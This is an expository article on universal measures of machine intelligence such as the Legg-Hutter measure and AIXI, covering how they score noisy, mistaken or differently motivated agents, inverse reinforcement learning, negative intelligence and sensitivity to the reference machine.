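# Universal measures of intelligence for imperfect agents, and their use in inferring goals

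## Agents, environments and the two questions

A universal measure of intelligence is a mathematical function that scores any agent, whether a person, an animal or a program, regardless of how it works inside. Such measures draw on algorithmic information theory, which measures the information in an object by the length of the programs that produce it, and reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from reward. The best known measure comes from *Universal Intelligence* (2007), by the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. They reduced the definitions that psychologists and AI researchers had offered to one phrase, "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and turned it into a formula. They wanted an absolute scale because an IQ score places a person within a population of other people, and a relative score means little for machines, whose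 abilities can differ by orders of magnitude and whose population changes as the technology does.

Much of the theory around that formula concerns ideal agents. Actual agents make mistakes, run out of time, believe false things and pursue goals their examiners did not have in mind. Measuring such agents with the formula is a problem, but the formula might also be used in reverse, to infer an agent's capability and goals from a record of its actions.

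### The interaction loop

In this literature, an agent and an environment take turns. The agent chooses an action from a finite set, and the environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward. Most authors keep the reward between 0 and 1. The sequence of all actions and percepts so far is the history. The agent's policy, written π, is the rule by which it chooses its next action from the history. A policy may be deterministic or assign probabilities to actions. The environment, written μ, assigns a probability to each possible next percept, given the history. The set-up does not restrict what implements π, and Legg and Hutter even allow it to be a human pushing buttons on a keyboard.

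Their example is a betting game. Each round, someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and before they settle the player guesses whether there will be zero, one or two heads. A right guess wins both coins and a wrong guess wins nothing. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the winnings (a dollar or nothing) are the reward. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time, and zero and two heads a quarter of the time each, so always guessing "one" earns an average of 50 cents a round, the most any policy can average. With biased coins, another guess may be better, and a good player would notice after a while and switch.

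To compare policies one needs a single number for a whole stream of rewards. The standard choice is the discounted value:

V(π, μ) = (1/Γ) · E[γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …]

Here r₁, r₂, … are the rewards, γ is a discount rate between 0 and 1, Γ is the sum γ + γ² + γ³ + …, and E is the average over all the histories that π and μ can produce together. Dividing by Γ keeps the value between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.95, a reward of 0.7 counts for about 0.42 if it is ten steps ahead and about 0.004 if it is a hundred steps ahead.

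The discount rate γ can change which of two agents ranks higher. Legg and Hutter imagine one agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per cycle and keeps using it, and another that explores for 80 cycles at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 in every cycle. At γ = 0.95, the first has a value of about 0.9 and the second about 0.21. At γ = 0.999, the first is still at about 0.9, but the second rises to about 0.94. Legg and Hutter did not want a definition of intelligence to depend on such a parameter, so their own measure omits discounting and includes only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1.

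In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) define a policy as optimal for a given environment if it attains the highest possible value after every history, including histories that the policy would never produce. This definition does not depend on whether the agent could have known which environment it was in.

### Reward and utility

Legg and Hutter include reward in the loop because an examiner cannot explain a goal to a dog, or to most programs, but can reward the behaviour that counts as success. In a narrow sense the agent's goal is then always to collect reward, while in a broad sense it is whatever the environment rewards. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) gives the example of chess, where the reward is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at all other times.

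A utility function, written U, is more general than a reward because it scores whole histories. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) defines it as assigning a number between 0 and 1 to every finite history of actions and observations, with reward-seeking as the special case in which the number comes from a reward signal. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009) defines it over infinite sequences of perceptions. Any discounted sum of rewards is a utility function, but a utility function need not correspond to any signal that the agent receives. For example, a player of the coin game might care only that her guesses repeat the sequence none, one, two. The game awards no coins for following that pattern, so an observer who counts her winnings will think she is a poor player, though she is perfect by her own U. The examiner knows the reward because he built it into the environment,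 but he does not know her U.

### Kolmogorov complexity and the Solomonoff prior

Scoring an agent over "a wide range of environments" requires a weight for each environment, and the weights cannot all be equal because there are infinitely many environments. The usual solution is to give simpler environments more weight. Legg and Hutter motivate this with a question from intelligence tests: what follows 2, 4, 6, 8? Almost everyone says 10. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also yields 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, but gives 58 next. The test implicitly applies Occam's razor by counting 58 as wrong because the rule behind it is needlessly complicated.

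Kolmogorov complexity defines precisely how complicated a string of bits is. The complexity K(x) of a string x is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that outputs x on a fixed universal computer, called the reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print a zero a trillion times. A string of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly has no short program, and the shortest one does little more than write out the bits. This is because there are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits.

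K depends on which universal machine runs the programs, but switching machines changes it by at most a constant that is the same for every string. Any universal machine can simulate any other if it first reads a translator program. A program for the old machine therefore works on the new one once the translator is added, which increases its length by a fixed amount. The same holds in the other direction. A translator of a few thousand bits is negligible next to a trillion random bits, but for short strings the choice of machine can determine which of two counts as simpler.

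The Solomonoff prior, which Ray Solomonoff introduced in the 1960s, gives each computable hypothesis μ about the environment a weight of 2^−K(μ), so each additional bit in the hypothesis's shortest program halves its weight. Hutter describes this as a compromise between Epicurus's advice to keep every hypothesis that fits the evidence and Occam's preference for the simplest. The computable hypotheses include random environments such as the coin game, because a program can compute the probabilities of the tosses even though no program determines their outcomes.

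An additive constant in K becomes a multiplicative constant in the prior, so if two machines differ by ten bits on an environment's complexity, their weights for it differ by a factor of about a thousand. This does little harm to pure prediction. Leike and Hutter recall that the number of wrong predictions the prior makes on a computable sequence has a bound proportional to the sequence's complexity, so changing the machine adds at most a constant number of errors. Agents that act as well as predict have no such guarantee. This matters for the Legg-Hutter measure Υ, which sums an agent's value over all computable environments with these weights, and for AIXI, the uncomputable agent that maximises Υ.

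### Four ways to fall short

An agent is non-optimal if it does not maximise the objective someone judges it by. The coin game, with fair coins and money as the objective, is enough to distinguish the main causes of non-optimality.

- **Noise.** A player knows that "one" is the best guess but says something else by accident in a tenth of the rounds. She averages 47.5 cents.
- **False belief.** A player is convinced that the coins favour heads, never revises that view, and always guesses "two". He averages 25 cents.
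- **Limited computation.** A player has memory for only the last toss and guesses that it will repeat. She averages 37.5 cents.
- **A different goal.** A player wants the house to keep its money and always guesses "two". He also averages 25 cents, which is the lowest figure possible and, for him, the best.

The man with the false belief and the man with the different goal have the same policy, so an observer cannot tell them apart, however many rounds they play with these coins.

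*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) lists some human errors that researchers have built into their models: myopia, false beliefs, and hyperbolic discounting, a steep preference for the near future that makes people abandon their own plans as the moment approaches. *Getting to Know One Another* (2020), on robots that work alongside people, adds risk sensitivity and pedagogy, where someone exaggerates a movement to teach it. Several of these do not fit neatly into one category. Turning down a favourable but risky bet is a mistake if the person's objective is average winnings, but not if her utility function penalises risk. The teacher's exaggerated movement is inefficient only for an observer who thinks the goal was to move the object.

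Ignorance needs separate treatment because it can make an intelligent agent fail where a less intelligent one succeeds. In a thought experiment by Legg and Hutter, a questioner lays out twenty ten-dollar notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each in turn. The player wins the note by saying yes and loses it by saying no. By the thirteenth note, any sensible player has learned to say yes every time, but the questioner shoots anyone who says yes to that note. A player not intelligent enough to have noticed the pattern may say no and survive. Failure in a single environment is therefore weak evidence about intelligence, which is one reason to average over many environments.

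### Inferring goals from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward or utility function from an agent's observed behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the problem for optimal behaviour. The observer knows how the agent's actions change the state of the world, has either the agent's full policy or a sample of its trajectories, and looks for a reward function under which that behaviour is optimal. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they intended IRL for modelling how humans and animals learn, and for supplying a reward function to an artificial agent that has to do well in the same domain. Although the behaviour can often be copied directly, a reward function is usually a much shorter description, and it can still guide an agent in environments the demonstrator never encountered.

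Even with an optimal demonstrator, the problem has too many solutions. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) points out that a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, since it makes every policy optimal. A contrived utility function that rewards doing exactly what the agent did also fits. Ng and Russell used a heuristic to choose among the solutions, preferring the reward function that most sharply separates the observed policy from the alternatives. Many later methods allow for error by assuming that the agent is noisily rational, so that it chooses better actions more often but not always. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, object that human errors are systematic. If someone makes the same mistake every day, such a method infers that they want the result.

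### The two questions

Given an agent's policy, we can ask how intelligent it is and what the agent is trying to do. Legg and Hutter answer the first question by assuming the goal is to maximize reward, while Ng and Russell answer the second by assuming the agent acts optimally. We can't make either assumption about an agent whose ability and goals are both unknown.

Suppose a chess player has lost every game on record. If she wanted to win, she is about as bad as a player can be. If she wanted to lose, because she had taken a bribe or was humouring a child, she succeeded every time, and perhaps with some skill, since it takes foresight to lose to a beginner who keeps giving pieces away. To judge her ability from these moves, an observer has to assume something about her goal, and to infer her goal, he has to assume something about her ability. A master who leaves her queen undefended probably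 meant to, while a novice probably did not. Legg and Hutter assume in their measure that the agent wants the reward, so an agent that throws every game can score below one that moves at random. They accept this when they rank the random agent lowest only among those "not actively trying to perform badly".

One could look for a measure of intelligence that favours no particular goal. A 2025 essay, *measuring intelligence and reverse engineering goals*, observes that it would be silly to call a paperclip-making machine stupid because it makes few staples. It suggests judging agents by how well they achieve what nearly any goal requires, such as harnessing energy. This still makes an assumption about goals, though a weaker one. The essay acknowledges that an agent whose goal was to die as fast as possible would score badly even if it pursued that goal well.

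Armstrong and Mindermann put the chess player's case in symbols. Let R be a reward function, and let p be a planner that maps reward functions to policies and contains all of the agent's errors and biases. The observed policy is p(R). Define a reversed planner, −p, that does with any reward function what p would do with its negative. Applied to −R, the reversed planner also yields p(R). If (p, R) is a skilled player who wants to lose, then (−p, −R) is a player who wants to win but picks, with equal precision, the moves that prevent it. Both players make the same move in every position, so observing more games cannot distinguish them.

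The record can rule out ordinary clumsiness. A clumsy player who wants to win will sometimes beat a weak enough opponent, so a player who loses even to people trying to lose is not merely clumsy. Such a player is either losing on purpose or wants to win but has a reversed planner, which consistently picks losing moves. Nearly anyone would dismiss the reversed planner as absurd. They would probably be right, but they would be relying on a belief about planners that did not come from the games.

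## The Legg-Hutter measure and how it scores imperfect agents

A chess player who loses every game poses no puzzle for Legg and Hutter, because they give every agent the same objective, which is to collect reward. To turn "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" into a number, they need a class of environments, a score for the agent in each one, and weights for adding up the scores. Their formula is

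Υ(π) = Σ 2^−K(μ) · V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ in a class E. V(π, μ) is the average total reward that an agent with policy π collects in μ, and K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ.

### The parts of the formula

The class E has to be wide because the definition is meant to capture breadth. Legg and Hutter observe that Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player if someone changed the rules of chess, while IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers had reworked it. They restrict E to environments whose probabilities a program can compute. There are uncountably many conceivable environments, so some have no finite description and no computer could run them as a test, and most have little structure for an agent to learn. The restricted class is still infinite, with no upper limit on complexity. Some critics object that the real universe may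 not be computable. Legg and Hutter answer that no known law of physics is uncomputable in this sense, and that even if one were found, a computable approximation would remain accurate over a huge range of situations.

Every environment in E must also keep its total reward at or below 1, which takes the place of discounting. A discount rate γ amounts to a planning horizon of about 1/(1 − γ) steps (20 steps at γ = 0.95), and for every horizon some task needs a longer one. Looking five moves ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess. With a cap on the total, V is simply the expected sum of rewards:

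V(π, μ) = E[r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …] ≤ 1

Each environment's definition then includes the relative value of early and late rewards. The coin game pays a dollar per right guess forever, so it does not qualify for E. It would qualify if it paid 1/2 for a right guess in the first round, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third and so on. Always guessing "one" is worth 0.5 in that version, and if a player needs three rounds to understand the game, only 1/8 of the money is left to win by then.

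The cap on reward looks strange if the environment is the whole universe, because there is no reason the universe would limit anyone's reward. Legg and Hutter reply that reward is an interpretation of the state of the world, not part of the universe itself. In people, that interpretation happens inside the body, as when touching something hot causes pain. A more accurate model would separate the goal system from both the agent and the environment, and the goal system would observe the environment and issue rewards. Legg and Hutter include the goal system in the environment for simplicity. They do not put it under the agent's control, because a perfect agent could then always give itself the maximum reward.

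The weight 2^−K(μ) depends on how complex an environment is, not on how hard it is to do well there. Legg and Hutter imagine an intricate environment that pays the maximum reward whatever the agent does. An agent would struggle to predict its next observation, but doing nothing would be an optimal policy. They weight by complexity so that agents that use Occam's razor do better on average, and the razor applies to hypotheses about the environment rather than to plans for collecting reward.

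Programs on the reference machine are prefix-free, meaning no valid program is the beginning of another. The weights therefore add up to at most 1, so Υ lies between 0 and 1. An environment whose shortest program has 30 bits can contribute at most about a billionth to the score. Simple environments therefore affect the score most, although which environments count as simple depends on the reference machine.

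### Why AIXI has the highest score

Legg and Hutter (2006), in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, rewrote the whole sum as an agent's performance in one environment:

Υ(π) = V(π, ξ)

Here ξ is a mixture of all the environments in E, each in proportion to its weight. It works like a lottery that draws environment μ with probability 2^−K(μ) and places the agent in it without revealing which one it is. (If the weights add up to less than 1, the lottery sometimes draws nothing and the agent earns nothing.) The agent's average reward from the lottery is its expected reward in each environment multiplied by the probability of drawing that environment, summed over all environments, which is the formula for Υ. In *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence*, Alexander, Du and colleagues (2023) proved more generally that any measure that averages expected reward over computable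 environments is equivalent to performance in some single environment, provided that the weights sum to 1 and the expected running total of rewards always stays between −1 and 1.

Maximising Υ is thus a planning problem in the single environment ξ. After each history, the best agent assigns each environment μ a probability proportional to 2^−K(μ) times the probability that μ would have produced the percepts so far. It then considers all possible continuations and takes the action with the highest expected future reward. Nobody can build this agent, called AIXI, because K is uncomputable.

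In a made-up example, two environments each have a left and a right button, and a correct press earns a reward of 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second, and so on. In environment A, which has weight 1/2, left is always correct. In environment B, which has weight 1/4, right is always correct. An agent that starts with left, and switches if it gets no reward, earns a total of 1 in A and 1/2 in B, so it scores 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 1/2 = 0.625. An agent that starts with right, and switches if it gets no reward, scores 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1 = 0.5. The best policy is therefore to start with left, even though this does worse in B.

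The agent with the highest Υ can therefore lose to others in particular environments. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argues that a passenger in a self-driving car would be safer with Google's driving system than with AIXI, because the Google system starts with knowledge of our environment, although it would do worse than AIXI in environments unrelated to driving. Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no agent can beat it in one environment without doing worse in another. This is a weak guarantee, because in the two-button case the agent that starts with right is also Pareto optimal. No agent that earns the full 1 in B can earn more than 1/2 in A.

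A stronger theorem is that AIXI's performance approaches the optimum in every environment where a general agent can achieve this. Some environments make this impossible. In Hutter's example, AIXI, like any other agent, has to guess between two unmarked doors, one leading to plentiful reward and the other to none, with no way back.

### The ranking of agents

Legg and Hutter's 2007 paper compares a series of agents to test the definition against intuition. The random agent scores lowest of those not trying to fail. Its score is above zero because some environments give high rewards whatever the agent does, but it cannot exploit even the simplest regularity. Deep Blue also scores very low. It plays chess extremely well, but it can do nothing else, and the chess environment has a small weight.

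Legg and Hutter rank a very simple learner, the basic agent, above both. It keeps a table of the rewards that have followed each action after each observation. It takes the action with the best record 90% of the time and acts at random otherwise. The table does not include the agent's previous action, so the agent fails in an environment that rewards an action only when it differs from the one before. Alternating between "up" and "down" would earn every reward, but neither action is better in itself, so the table does not help the agent choose. An agent whose table covers the last two actions, observations and rewards can discover the pattern, and it ranks higher.

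This agent with the longer memory is still short-sighted. In an environment with a playground slide, resting at the bottom in round k gives a reward of 2^−k/16. Climbing gives no reward, but sliding down in round k gives 2^−k. Repeatedly climbing and sliding yields more than five times as much total reward as resting, but the agent rests, apart from an occasional random climb, because it maximises only its next reward. Legg and Hutter's next agent adds up its estimates for the next two rewards, so it climbs. They rank it higher again, with AIXI at the top of the scale.

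Legg and Hutter leave open how well a human would score on their measure. A person should be able to exploit the structure of extremely simple environments, but much of the brain specialises in processing signals from the senses. They wonder whether people would score much higher than some machine learning algorithms.

The order is plausible, but the arguments for it are loose. Legg and Hutter reason that each new learner can adapt to every regularity its predecessor could, and so will generally do better. But a larger table takes longer to fill, so the simpler learner may score higher where most of the reward comes early. The basic agent could even score lower than the random agent in the alternating environment, because it tends to repeat the action with the better record, and repeating an action earns nothing there. The ranking holds if such cases carry little total weight, but Legg and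 Hutter do not calculate that weight. They acknowledge that for more complex agents, it is usually difficult to establish which one has the higher Υ.

### How one score treats different imperfections

The following example is constructed. Suppose there are only three environments, with weights 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, so that a perfect agent scores 0.875.

| Agent | Reward in the simplest (weight 1/2) | Reward in the middle one (1/4) | Reward in the most complex (1/8) | Υ |
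|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Mediocre generalist | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Capable agent with slips | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.79 |
| Skilled reward-minimiser | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The specialist narrowly beats the generalist because it is good at the simplest environment. This is consistent with Deep Blue's low ranking, since a specialist that was perfect only in the most complex environment would score 0.125. An agent that was perfect in the middle and most complex environments, but hopeless in the simplest, would score 0.375, still less than the specialist's 0.50. Breadth raises Υ much more when it extends to simple environments than to complex ones.

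Agents with very different abilities can also get the same score. An agent that earns 4/7 of the available reward in every environment scores 0.50, as the specialist does. Nobody could predict from these scores that in the most complex environment this agent would earn 0.57 and the specialist nothing.

Υ depends only on the reward an agent collects, so the capable agent's lost tenth could be due to noise, a false belief or limited memory. Υ also doesn't measure how often an agent errs. An agent that answers wrongly one time in ten collects 0.9 on average in an environment that gives a reward of 0.01 for each right answer over 100 rounds. If the rewards stop after the first wrong answer, the same agent gives only about nine right answers before it fails and collects about 0.09. An error-prone agent's score therefore depends on how much weight Υ gives to environments where a single error forfeits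 much of the reward.

The reward-minimiser has to work out what produces reward in order to avoid it, so it may need as much skill as a perfect agent, yet it scores 0. A stone also scores 0 if all three environments give reward only for action. An agent that chose at random and collected half the reward in each environment would score 0.44, far above the minimiser.

An agent also scores lower if its goals differ from the examiner's. In the coin game, the player who wants her guesses to repeat the sequence none, one, two averages 33 cents a round, while someone who wants money can average 50. She would get the highest score only under a measure that scored agents by their own goals.

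### Negative intelligence

Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, distinguish the minimiser from the stone by letting environments punish as well as reward. Each reward, and the expected total in each environment, lies between −1 and 1. They have to exclude environments where the running total of rewards never converges, such as one that alternates forever between rewards of +1 and −1.

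The dual of an agent π, written π̄, behaves as π would if every reward in the history had the opposite sign. If π is good at finding rewards, π̄ is equally good at finding punishments. The dual of an environment μ, written μ̄, responds as μ would if every reward in the history had the opposite sign, and it also reverses the sign of each reward it gives. The interaction between π̄ and μ̄ takes the same course as the one between π and μ, but with the sign of every reward reversed, so V(π̄, μ̄) = −V(π, μ). Replacing μ with μ̄, whose dual is μ, gives V(π̄, μ) = −V(π, μ̄).

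To extend this result to Υ, Alexander and Hutter need μ and μ̄ to have the same weight, which not every reference machine gives them. They show how to modify any machine so that it does, given a suitable encoding of histories. Every program for the new machine starts with one of two keywords, POS or NEG. After POS, the machine runs the rest of the program as before, and after NEG, it also reverses the signs of all rewards. Every environment then has a mirror image with an equally short program, so the two have the same weight. Since the dual agent's reward in each environment is minus the original agent's reward in the mirror image, summing over environments gives Υ(π̄) = −Υ(π).

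In the constructed example, the keyword adds one bit to each program, which halves the weights to 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16. Each environment now has a mirror image of equal weight that punishes whatever the original rewards.

- A perfect reward-seeker earns 1 in each original and avoids all punishment in the mirror images, so it scores 0.44.
- The skilled minimiser earns 0 in the originals and −1 in the mirror images, so it scores −0.44.
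- The stone earns 0 everywhere and scores 0.
- The random agent collects half the reward in each original and half the punishment in its mirror image, so it also scores 0.

Any agent that ignores rewards is its own dual, so on a symmetric machine its score equals its own negative and must be 0. Alexander and Hutter regard this as a reason to choose a symmetric machine, because an agent that blindly repeats one action should get no credit for the environments that happen to reward that action. But the result also applies to capable agents. Deep Blue chose its moves from the position on the board, without consulting a reward signal, so it scores exactly 0, the same as the random agent. So does a brilliant agent that pursues its own goal and ignores the examiner's rewards.

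An agent with a negative score may still be intelligent. Alexander and Hutter note that getting every question wrong on a true-false test is as hard as getting every question right. They quote Socrates, who argued that an ignorant person trying to lie would often tell the truth by accident, while a wise one could lie consistently. One could therefore use the absolute value |Υ| to measure intelligence. Alexander and Hutter consider both measures valid. Υ measures performance, and |Υ| measures the ability to push rewards consistently to one extreme or the other.

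Taking the absolute value gives a positive score to the chess player who loses on purpose. It gives the same score to a player with a reversed planner, who wants to win but consistently picks losing moves, so the score can't be used to tell whether a player wants to win or lose. An agent whose actions do not depend on reward still scores 0.

### Mixtures of agents

Alexander and Hutter also gave an informal argument for symmetry, using an agent that tosses a coin before it starts, then acts as π throughout if the coin lands heads and as π̄ throughout if it lands tails. Intuitively, this agent's score should be the average of the scores of π and π̄. Alexander and colleagues later proved this for any finite number of agents with any weights, inspired by sortition, the practice of choosing office-holders by lottery.

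The difficulty is that a policy is only a rule that assigns probabilities to actions given a history, so it has no private memory in which to store the result of a coin toss. Alexander and colleagues solve this by inferring the result from the agent's own past actions. If the component agents π₁, π₂, … have weights w₁, w₂, …, the mixture takes action a after history h with probability

Σ wᵢ Pᵢ(ha) / Σ wᵢ Pᵢ(h)

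where Pᵢ(h) is the probability that πᵢ would take the actions in h, given the percepts in h, and ha is the history h followed by a. This is Bayes' rule applied to the question of which agent is acting. Take an equal mixture of two coin-game players, one who always guesses "one" and one who always guesses "two". The first guess is equally likely to be either. If it is "one", the player who always guesses "two" cannot be the one acting, so the mixture guesses "one" for ever. It averages 37.5 cents a round, halfway between 50 and 25.

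The mixture has to stick to its initial choice. In the environment that rewards only alternating, an agent that always goes up and an agent that always goes down both earn nothing, so their mixture earns nothing too. An agent that chose again between up and down in every round would earn half of the available reward.

The mixture's expected reward in every environment is the weighted average of its components' rewards, so its Υ is the weighted average of their scores and cannot fall below the lowest or exceed the highest. Υ therefore does not distinguish an erratic agent from a steady one. In the three-environment example, an agent with a 90% chance of being perfect for the whole interaction and a 10% chance of earning nothing scores 0.79, the same as the capable agent with slips.

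Suppose an agent reaches a point where it goes left with probability 0.6 and right with probability 0.4. By the averaging rule, its score is the average of the scores of two otherwise identical agents that go left there with probability 0.65 and 0.55, so it cannot be higher than both. Alexander and colleagues conclude that any agent that outscores all slightly different agents must be deterministic in every situation it can reach, and that access to a genuine random number generator does not help an agent score higher. If an occasional slip at some point in the history raises an agent's score, making the same move there every time would raise it further.

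The rule also completes the argument for symmetry. An equal mixture of π and π̄ is its own dual, meaning that it is indifferent to the sign of reward, and its score is the average of Υ(π) and Υ(π̄). If a measure gives 0 to every agent that is its own dual, this average must be 0, so Υ(π̄) = −Υ(π). Any weighted sum of expected rewards that gives these agents 0 must therefore give skilled minimisers negative scores.

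Alexander and colleagues also ask which groups of agents a single environment can separate from all others, so that every member earns more than every non-member, or every member earns less. They prove that this is possible only if every mixture of members is a member and every mixture of non-members is a non-member. The group of agents with a high |Υ| on a symmetric machine fails this condition, because an equal mixture of a skilled reward-seeker and its dual scores 0. So no single environment can separate the agents that are skilled at either seeking or avoiding reward from the rest.

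## Dependence on the reference machine and on the choice of environments

The weights in Υ come from program lengths, which depend on the reference machine. In 2006 Legg and Hutter chose a single machine, because changing the machine alters K by at most a constant. But they cautioned, both then and in 2007, that a different machine can change which of two agents ranks higher.

### Why the constant matters

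A program that predicts a sequence sees the next bit regardless of what it guessed, so a bad prior causes only a limited number of mistakes before the evidence corrects it.

A score has no such correction, because Υ is a weighted sum and a new machine can multiply one environment's weight while dividing another's. In the example with a left and a right button, environment A (left is always correct) had weight 1/2 and environment B (right is always correct) had weight 1/4. The agent that starts with left scored 0.625, and the agent that starts with right scored 0.5. On a machine where A's shortest program is one bit longer and B's is one bit shorter, the weights swap, and so do the scores, which reverses the agents' ranking.

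The agent's learning also suffers. An agent sees only the consequences of what it does, so a false belief about an untried action can last forever. Leike and Hutter point out that AIXI learns to predict the value of its own actions but generally not the value of actions it never takes.

### The dogmatic prior

Leike and Hutter use this gap to make AIXI imitate any computable policy π, however foolish. They work with discounted rewards and a slightly larger class of environments than Legg and Hutter's. They first define an environment ν that depends on π. As long as the agent does what π would do, ν produces percepts with the same probabilities as the ordinary mixture ξ. After the first departure from π, ν pays a reward of 0 for ever, which Leike and Hutter call hell. They then form a new mixture, for some small ε:

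ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

Every environment in the class still has a positive weight in ξ′. Universality requires only this, so ξ′ is also a universal mixture, like ξ.

Suppose ε is 0.01 and AIXI uses ξ′. While AIXI follows π, ν and ξ make identical predictions, so no observation can change their relative odds, and AIXI stays about 99% confident that departing from π leads to hell. Departing earns nothing in ν and at most 1 in ξ, so AIXI values it at less than 0.01. It values following π at whatever π would earn in ξ. If that is more than 0.01, AIXI follows π. It departs only when π would earn almost nothing.

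With discounting, the rewards after some step k hardly count. Leike and Hutter choose ε small enough to keep AIXI obedient until then, and it follows that AIXI's value in every environment is as close as they like to that of π. For example, a policy that predicts only every third bit of a sequence correctly earns an average of 1/3. AIXI with the matching dogmatic prior earns the same and loses to random guessing. (An AIXI that cared only about its next reward would escape, since no threat about the future could deter it.)

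Leike and Hutter attribute the problem to a lack of exploration. In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Leike (2016) proved an objective guarantee for another Bayesian agent, whose value converges to that of the optimal policy. This agent uses Thompson sampling, drawing an environment at random from its current beliefs and acting for a while as if that environment were the true one. But guarantees about the distant future do not rule out disaster before then, and Leike and Hutter had already warned that an agent can satisfy one by walking into a trap, where rewards are very low but the best remaining policy is easy to find.

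### Rigged scores

The same constructions work on Υ, and Leike and Hutter draw several results from them.

- For any computable policy there is a universal mixture under which it scores within ε of the maximum. "Do nothing" is one such policy.
- For any AIXI there is a mixture under which it scores at most ε, although other policies score at least 1 − ε. Nearly all the weight goes to an environment where AIXI's first action leads to hell and any other first action leads to a reward of 1 for ever.
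- An AIXI built with a suitable dogmatic prior scores within ε of the minimum under the ordinary mixture.

AIXI was also known to be Pareto optimal on every reference machine, but Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal. Suppose another policy does better than π in some environment. Then the two policies must act differently after some history. Some computable environment reproduces that history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent acts as π does and 0 forever otherwise. The other policy does worse than π there, so it cannot be at least as good as π in every environment.

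Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, showed that for any environment, some universal machine gives it half the weight. On this machine the one-bit program "1" computes the chosen environment. Programs that start with one to n zeros and then a 1 never halt, and a program for any other environment has to start with n + 1 zeros, so all the other environments together weigh less than 2⁻ⁿ. If the chosen environment is chess and n is 10, a Deep Blue that always wins scores about 1/2, and all other environments together can add less than a thousandth to any agent's score. Deep Blue then scores well above the basic learning agent, which Legg and Hutter ranked higher.

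If two agents earn different rewards in some environment, each does better than the other somewhere, because neither can be at least as good as the other everywhere. Hibbard's construction then gives one reference machine that ranks the first agent higher and another that ranks the second agent higher.

### No free lunch

Hibbard showed that, in a finite setting, the measure becomes useless if every environment gets the same weight to avoid favouring some over others. His environments are machines with finitely many states, in which the current state and the agent's action determine the next state, the observation and the reward. If all machines with the same number of states have equal weight and no state recurs during the test, every agent, however capable, gets the same score. That score is the average of the possible rewards, or 0.5 if the possible rewards are 0 and 1.

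For any state and action, the proof pairs each environment with another that differs only in the reward for that action in that state. Because the state cannot occur twice, the agent has the same experience in both environments until it reaches that state, so it is equally likely to reach it in either. Each possible reward is therefore equally common at every step, and nothing the agent has learned helps it find the higher ones.

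Hibbard defends the seemingly artificial ban on recurring states by arguing that the second law of thermodynamics prevents the physical universe from returning exactly to an earlier state. He concludes that the weights must allow agents to predict the future from the past. He also wants the score to depend on many environments, to exclude reference machines like the one that favours chess.

Using a universal machine does not guarantee that Hibbard's first constraint is met. Leike and Hutter construct a universal machine that makes every policy optimal for agents with two actions and a lifetime of m steps. The machine reads the first m bits of every program as a mask and flips the agent's action wherever the mask has a 1. All masks are the same length, so they have equal weight, and averaging over them cancels any effect of the agent's choices. Leike and Hutter call this machine unnatural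 because its shortest program is longer than m bits and the construction fails for longer lifetimes.

A measure therefore needs some bias towards environments with learnable patterns to rank agents at all. But many biases would satisfy Hibbard's constraint, and they can produce different rankings of the same agents.

### The weight of simple environments

Even when the reference machine is not rigged, a small share of environments determines most of the score. Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, objects that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, while an agent's score depends almost entirely on those at or below 100. If two agents perform equally well everywhere except in one environment of 101 bits, which one agent masters and the other fails completely, their scores differ by about 4 × 10⁻³¹.

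The figure of 100 is only an illustration. Infinitely many environments lie above any cut-off, and their combined weight depends on the machine. On a machine that requires every program to begin with 100 wasted bits, no environment has a complexity of 100 or less. Hibbard's version of the point holds for every machine. For any ε, a finite number of environments determine all but ε of the score.

Hibbard doubts that this weighting suits a measure of intelligence. Occam's razor favours short programs as an agent's answers, but here the programs are the questions, and longer ones tend to be harder. Lucky guesses in the first few steps of simple environments may count for more than good decisions in difficult ones. He concedes that no weighting of this kind can avoid the problem, because infinitely many positive weights with a finite total must shrink towards zero.

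### Choosing a natural machine

One way to avoid a rigged reference machine is to limit the complexity of the machine itself, for example its number of states and symbols, as Legg and Hutter suggested. They expected highly intelligent agents to score about the same on any simple machine, and they reported that the ranking of their simple agents was not very sensitive to natural choices of machine, but they gave no calculation for either claim.

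A *natural* universal machine has proved hard to define. Leike and Hutter describe an attempt by Markus Müller, who considered the probability that one universal machine simulates another, based on the length of the translator program required. A stationary distribution, which these simulation steps would leave unchanged, would have identified the natural machines, but none exists.

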